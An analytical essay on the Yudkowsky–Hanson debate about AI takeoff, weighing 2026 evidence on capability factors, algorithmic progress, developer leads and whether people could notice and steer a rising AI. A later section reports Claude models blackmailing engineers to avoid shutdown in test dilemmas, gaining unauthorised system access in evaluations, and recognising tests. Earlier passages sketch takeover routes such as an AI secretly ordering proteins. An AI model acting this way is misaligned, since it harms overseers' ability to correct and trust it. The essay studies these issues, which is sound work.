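Hanson doubts that a single "smarts" number can describe an AI's abilities. If those abilities rise separately, there may be no single moment when an AI passes human level, and several AIs could each be best at something different, so one might not pull ahead of the others.

Researchers test this with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the figure at 90%, compared with the 40–60% usually given for general intelligence in humans. But that result comes from 19 models and five benchmarks. Those benchmarks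 did not include a test of hard general knowledge, on which scores had almost no correlation with coding scores.

The number of factors also depends on the models and the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models in which the largest factor, comprehension, explained only 33% of the variation the tests shared.

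In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked how much a single number leaves out about a model's abilities. Among 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the main factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and newer models tended to score higher on it. Zhu then used the other scores to predict models' scores on tests resembling paid work. A plain average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. With some other prediction methods, the three factors did no better than the average, but those methods fitted the data less well. One number therefore captures most of the differences between models, which is a better result for Yudkowsky than one would expect from Hanson's question.

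But these studies compare AIs with one another, not with people. Suppose every score depends on a single general ability, g, but an AI matches skilled people at programming when g is 3 and at running a company when g is 8. Factor analysis would find that one factor explains all the scores, yet the AI would be superhuman at programming long before it could run a company. So Hanson's doubt is still a reason to expect AI to pass human level gradually, one skill after another, even though abilities tend to rise together.

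### What architecture turned out to be worth

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, overtook systems built on hand-coded knowledge at nearly everything. By 2011 Hanson had already conceded that Cyc might have the wrong content or format.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had described the method that succeeded, which was to train neural networks on human writing. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky listed ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence, including running the best neural networks on a supercomputer as powerful as the brain. He granted that copying the brain or simulating evolution would work eventually, but didn't say the same of neural networks. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical architecture would be enough. But he added that an AI would have to inherit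 large chunks of what humanity already knows, and training on human writing is one way to do that.

They also differed over computing power. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but developers got their results with vastly more computing power. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a LessWrong post that scored both men's predictions, the amount used to train AI systems doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020.

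Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much better designs had contributed. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations, compared how much computing each needed to reach the same performance, and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs of 2023. Together the innovations made training about 3,360 times more efficient than with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network:

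| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models | 352 times |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 times |
| All the other innovations counted | 2.6 times |

These gains multiply, so it is fairest to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total. One architectural idea contributed far more than all the small improvements combined, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's account than to Hanson's. This result also fits Hanson's own guess about a power law.

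However, the gain depended on scale. In the smallest comparison, all the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient. A small team might therefore have found the Transformer only modestly useful and missed its importance. The figure of 352 is also uncertain, because the models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. Still, an architectural insight that helps greatly only with enormous computing power does not fit well with a story in which an AI takes off unnoticed on one machine.

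The Transformer didn't stay with its inventors either. Researchers at Google published it in 2017, and their competitors built on it.

### Can one developer keep a lead?

From Hanson's list of factors, you would expect short leads when information leaks and competitors share a standard design. But a shared design doesn't help everyone equally. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that better algorithms have helped developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones, because the gain from the Transformer grows with computing power.

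If ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons have, an AI with a three-month lead would be about 1.8 times as able as its nearest rival, and one with a six-month lead about three times as able. Neither lead is close to a decisive advantage.

But so far people have done most of the sharing, by publishing papers, changing jobs and copying what works. Yudkowsky's argument was about AIs that improve themselves. A company whose AI did all its research could keep the results to itself, so how quickly rivals catch up today is weak evidence of how quickly they would catch up then.

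### Who predicted better?

The 2023 post gave these verdicts:

| Question | Better prediction |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI arrive before brain emulations? | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AI systems easily exchange what they have learned? | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one project help others? | Hanson |
| Does computing power matter as much as algorithms? | Hanson |
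| Does AI need the knowledge humans have accumulated? | Unclear |
| Does progress come from many small insights? | Probably Hanson |

Overall it put Hanson slightly ahead. Its most doubtful verdict is the one on exchanging what AIs have learned. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* supported that verdict by pointing out that programmers reuse parts of trained networks and can merge two versions of an image generator by averaging the numbers inside them. Commenters objected that developers still can't transfer internal knowledge between two language models, and that they mostly train new systems from scratch. Yudkowsky did better on this question than the table suggests. Hanson's case is much stronger on the spread of improvements, which matters more for whether one project can get far ahead.

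The measurements by Gundlach and colleagues, in which one large insight outweighed the rest, also make the last verdict look less secure. The question about human knowledge has evidence on both sides. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying any human games. Hanson thought this showed little, because he had always expected narrow tools to manage without human knowledge. Language models, the most general systems, depend on it heavily.

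Yudkowsky judged the record differently, writing in 2021 that events since the debate had favoured his position over Hanson's. He wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had argued to Hanson. But he thought Hanson's position was even further from what happened, since GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a simpler architecture and broader abilities than Yudkowsky himself had argued for. The 2023 post reports that a search of the book didn't find the argument about simple architectures that Yudkowsky remembered making. The toaster passage does predict that a capable AI will be broad, but it doesn't say that its design will be simple.

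The success of simple designs also weakens Hanson's objection. He doubted that people would soon find an architecture good enough to change growth so much. Developers have since made AI systems much more capable by enlarging one published architecture, so rapid progress may not require another deep insight.

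## Could people notice such an AI and steer it in time?

The last two doubts in *Stuck In Throat* are about control. Even if an AI could improve very quickly, its makers might slow it down near human level and learn its goals, or brain emulations might think fast enough to keep up with it. Both ideas assume that somebody notices the AI in time to act.

### Would anyone notice?

Two days after the post, in *Whither Manufacturing?*, Hanson questioned a common picture of advanced nanotechnology, in which a fridge-sized machine makes anything you have a design for. He thought people had generalised too much from the personal computer. Big plants often produce goods more cheaply. When they process bulk materials, their output grows with volume, while the cost of the machinery grows roughly with surface area, so a plant with eight times the output costs about four times as much. Manufacturers also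 rely on skilled workers, and often don't know exactly how they achieve their quality.

In the comments, Hanson argued that the less manufacturing is done locally, the harder it will be for an AI to build the equipment for a takeover without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky replied that an AI somewhat smarter than people could explain away almost anything it did, and that it might need only a few custom proteins, which laboratories already ordered from outside suppliers. Hanson said this assumed extreme intelligence, because a week-old program that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into a tiny industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

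Yudkowsky did not answer this objection, and his next comment was about computing power. His own figures strengthen the objection. *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a turnaround of 72 hours for a protein order. A week has room for only two such orders in sequence, so the AI would have to get nearly everything right without experiments. A two-year foom would leave time for experiments, but it would also give people two years to notice the AI.

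Yudkowsky also argued that people might notice such an AI and still have no time to act. He had earlier described Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. In December 1942 Fermi ran the pile at k = 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky pointed out that at the same k, the output of a "prompt critical" sphere of plutonium can double in a tenth of a second.

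At that value, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations of fissions in either case, but the generations are longer in Fermi's pile. It needed some neutrons that emerge only after a delay, as the products of fission decay, whereas a prompt critical sphere can sustain its reaction with the neutrons that emerge at once. Fermi ran his pile for 28 minutes, long enough for fourteen doublings, or about a 16,000-fold increase. The reaction in the plutonium would grow by the same factor in 1.4 seconds. Yudkowsky argued that computers, like neutrons, already work much faster than human thought, so nobody can count on a warning.

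Fermi's experiment also illustrates what Hanson had in mind. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. He had his team pull out the last control rod in steps, announced in advance which step would make the reaction sustain itself, and predicted that the reading would level off before then. People can approach a dangerous threshold slowly if they know where it is. Yudkowsky drew a different lesson, that someone without the calculation might have expected 57 layers to behave much like 56. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. But Yudkowsky expected the sharpest jump when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, which is roughly where Hanson suggested slowing down.

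### Testing an AI's values before it is too strong

On 5 December, in *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, Hanson asked whether "Friendly AI" was meant to keep the winners of a race to build AI from treating the losers badly, or to keep the AI from rebelling against its makers. Yudkowsky chose rebellion "without the tiniest trace of hesitation". Hanson then added to his post that the makers already had good reason to avoid a rebellion, so most of the danger came from the most overconfident project leaders. He thought a project that took the problem seriously would isolate its AI, test the AI's values, and slow its development enough to track its progress. To persuade the overconfident, he suggested prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen.

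Yudkowsky agreed about the overconfident leaders but said that testing would not work, because the context was "not i.i.d.". Statisticians use "i.i.d." for cases drawn independently from the same source. Testing a thousand light bulbs from a production line tells you something about the next bulb because it comes from the same line. But people would be testing the AI while they could still switch it off, and its situation would be different once they couldn't. It may also have rewritten much of itself by then.

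Yudkowsky wanted goals that would survive a billion self-modifications in sequence. If each modification had a one-in-a-billion chance of damaging the goals, they would have only a 37% chance of surviving all billion. For a 99% chance, the risk per modification would have to fall to about one in 100 billion. Showing that by testing alone would take some 300 billion trials without a failure, which helps explain why he wanted a proof.

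But this calculation assumes that nobody ever repairs a mistake. An AI that cares about its present goals has a reason to check each change and undo the bad ones. The figure of a billion also assumes that the AI edits itself, but developers in 2026 mostly train new models and can test each one.

Hanson asked why testing an AI near human level, with its development slowed as needed, would teach people nothing useful about its values once it was far above that level. He also asked why it wouldn't be enough to convince other projects that the problem was as hard as Yudkowsky claimed, since they would then work on it too and wait for a solution. The book includes no reply to either question under the post.

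Yudkowsky was open to slowing down. The Friendly AI he described would wait to improve itself further until its goals had passed a sufficient check. But Hanson would use the extra time to watch how the AI behaved, while Yudkowsky would use it to try to prove something about the AI's design.

### What tests have revealed about AI models

Some evidence now bears on Hanson's question. The AI company Anthropic found that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers who were about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the problem largely to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. That training had worked well enough for chatbots, but the good behaviour did not carry over to models that could use tools and act for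 themselves. So Yudkowsky's objection can apply even when a model is no smarter than before.

They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests built to tempt it. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
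| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with explanations | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows scored almost the same, but the one trained to give advice did better on a broader assessment. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on temptations like those in the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warned that training on cases that resemble the test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

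Some good behaviour did carry over to situations quite unlike the training. Anthropic trained a model on documents about its constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This gives Hanson's view some support, since people found a fault, worked out its likely cause and reduced it in later models.

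A model may also recognise when it is being tested. According to a summary on the blog monkfrom.earth, Anthropic research from May 2026 translated Claude's internal activity into English and found that Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Claude rarely mentioned this awareness in its written reasoning. Because tests and real use can look different to a model, testers can't assume that its behaviour in tests represents its behaviour in real use, although these figures don't show that Claude behaves differently when it suspects a test.

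Reading what a model writes may also become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore wants to detect unwanted aims by inspecting a model's internal activity.

On the other hand, tests have given real warnings. In summer 2026 Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two traits of the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both traits in its published reports on earlier tests. That knowledge did not prevent the incidents, but the tests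 had provided useful information about how the models would behave outside the laboratory.

A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, because a model that blackmails someone in a test is capable of choosing blackmail, while a model that behaves well may only have learned to handle that kind of test. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thought most current language models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. None of these experiments followed a single AI from human level to far above it, so the largest change of situation in Yudkowsky's argument is still untested.

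### Could faster minds keep up?

Hanson's doubt about emulations depends on their arriving before the AI does. In *Emulations Go Foom*, on 22 November, he had described how that might happen. Once a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most fail within a decade, but eventually one group produces a sane and cooperative emulation, probably no more than about a year ahead of its closest rival. That group looks for ways to make emulations cheaper and starts selling them when they cost less than skilled workers. Meanwhile, information leaks out and regulators act slowly. The leading group may earn trillions, but Hanson couldn't see how it would get far enough ahead to take over the world.

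In this economy, the fastest emulations work on the most urgent projects, and watching a dangerous AI would presumably be one of them. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a person would experience a week as about nineteen years. Such speed would largely solve the reaction-time problem, which Hanson had called a key issue in the foom story.

Carl Shulman replied the same day, in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, that emulations could also cause an explosion. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can use emulations to improve emulation. Shulman let s stand for the total research done so far, h for the project's hardware, and e for the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. Research accumulates at the rate ds/dt = h · e, where e depends on s. If e is proportional to s, research grows exponentially, and with ten times the hardware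 it doubles in a tenth of the time. A government could supply the hardware from the country's server farms, and a project that had employed thousands of people would suddenly have millions of researchers.

Shulman thought steady growth would require a different relation between e and s for every amount of hardware. That is true only if the doubling time is fixed in advance, because growth doubles steadily whenever e is proportional to s. But he was right that a sudden increase in hardware would abruptly speed up the project.

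Hanson called the argument a basic economic confusion, because a firm that keeps its emulations for its own research gives up the rent it could have earned on them, so they aren't really cheap. Shulman answered that a firm that alone knew how to make cheap emulations would get far more research for its money than anyone else, and that selling them would risk revealing the secret. His answer seems right as long as the secret lasts, but Hanson expected it to leak.

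Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about how far anyone could trust the emulations. Shulman thought a government could choose loyal people to copy, test the copies exhaustively, and restore them from saved versions if their values drifted. Hanson doubted that copies would stay united, and asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight. The next day, in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, Shulman pointed out that most emulations in Hanson's economy would earn barely enough to rent their hardware and would expect deletion when better workers appeared. Owners could use workers obedient enough to accept this to take over the world, while workers who refused might seize the owners' wealth. This is a serious problem for using emulations as supervisors, because a large, fast workforce of them could itself be hard to control.

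Yudkowsky argued that emulations would soon fall behind an AI anyway. He described the human brain as "spaghetti code", a tangled program that nobody documented or designed for upgrades. An AI that found a better way to learn could install it in itself, but adding the same method to an emulated brain would be immensely harder. He thought running the brain faster would not make up for this, just as a chimpanzee can't do in a hundred years what a person does in ninety-five.

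But a supervisor only needs to recognise trouble and stop the AI while their abilities are still similar, and extra speed would help a great deal at that stage. Hanson's suggestion is therefore better than Yudkowsky's argument makes it look, provided that the emulations exist in time. Language models came first, and nobody has yet built a working emulation of a human brain. Other AI systems can also watch an AI at high speed, but they are not copies of people whose characters we already know.

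### What if Yudkowsky's premises were true?

Hanson accepted that if nobody could steer such an AI, anyone unable to stop rival projects should try to be first with a Friendly AI. He worried about people acting on that conclusion too early. In *Total Tech Wars*, the day before *Stuck In Throat*, he had written that a total war exists whenever any substantial group believes it does, because a group that expects the winner to take everything will refuse to share or cooperate, which forces everyone else to treat it as an enemy. People could see any big technology this way, so he wanted to know why AI was different.

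Yudkowsky answered that whether one project can take over depends on how abruptly the technology advances. If progress is smooth enough, no project can take over, even if none of them share. If progress is steeper, one project can pull ahead through compound growth, but only if projects don't share. If there is a sudden large jump, some project will get the chance to take over however much they share. Fear that one project will win can therefore help bring that about only in the second case, by discouraging sharing. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably fit the second case, but that AI fit the third.

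In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky was unhappy with Hanson's first answer, which was that he would fight in a total war. Yudkowsky wanted him to look for ways to avoid the war, such as regulations that slowed AI in favour of human enhancement. Yudkowsky's own fallback, if AIs could not improve fast enough to take over, was that emulations could set up a kind of constitution for the world's computers, controlled by a majority vote.

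Hanson replied that telling the world you are building an AI that will take it over sounds like a declaration of total war. He granted that a project might reasonably feel forced into it by its rivals, and said that on these assumptions he might join Yudkowsky's coalition. Yudkowsky objected that he cooperated with the world every time he went to a supermarket, and that his project had not stabbed anyone. Hanson compared the AI project to a person who shows that he means to step on an ant and badly underestimates what the ant can do. If new AIs can't easily take over the world, a project that announces such a plan could start a serious conflict for nothing.

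This is a good reason not to act on the accepted paragraph while its premises look improbable. People could also try to stop the race. Shulman preferred treaties backed by inspections to trusting whichever developer was ahead. James Miller was less hopeful, at least about emulations. In *Billion Dollar Bots* he feared that the American and Chinese militaries would both race, even though each would prefer that both go slowly.

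In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later and could use the resources for other things in the meantime. The experiments on Claude support him to some extent, since nobody in 2008 could have learned their findings from theory. But his advice to wait assumes that people will have time to use what they learn. In 2019, researchers had no AI systems to study that could carry out long tasks on their own. Now they do, so much of his reason for waiting has gone, even if AI improves as gradually as he expects.
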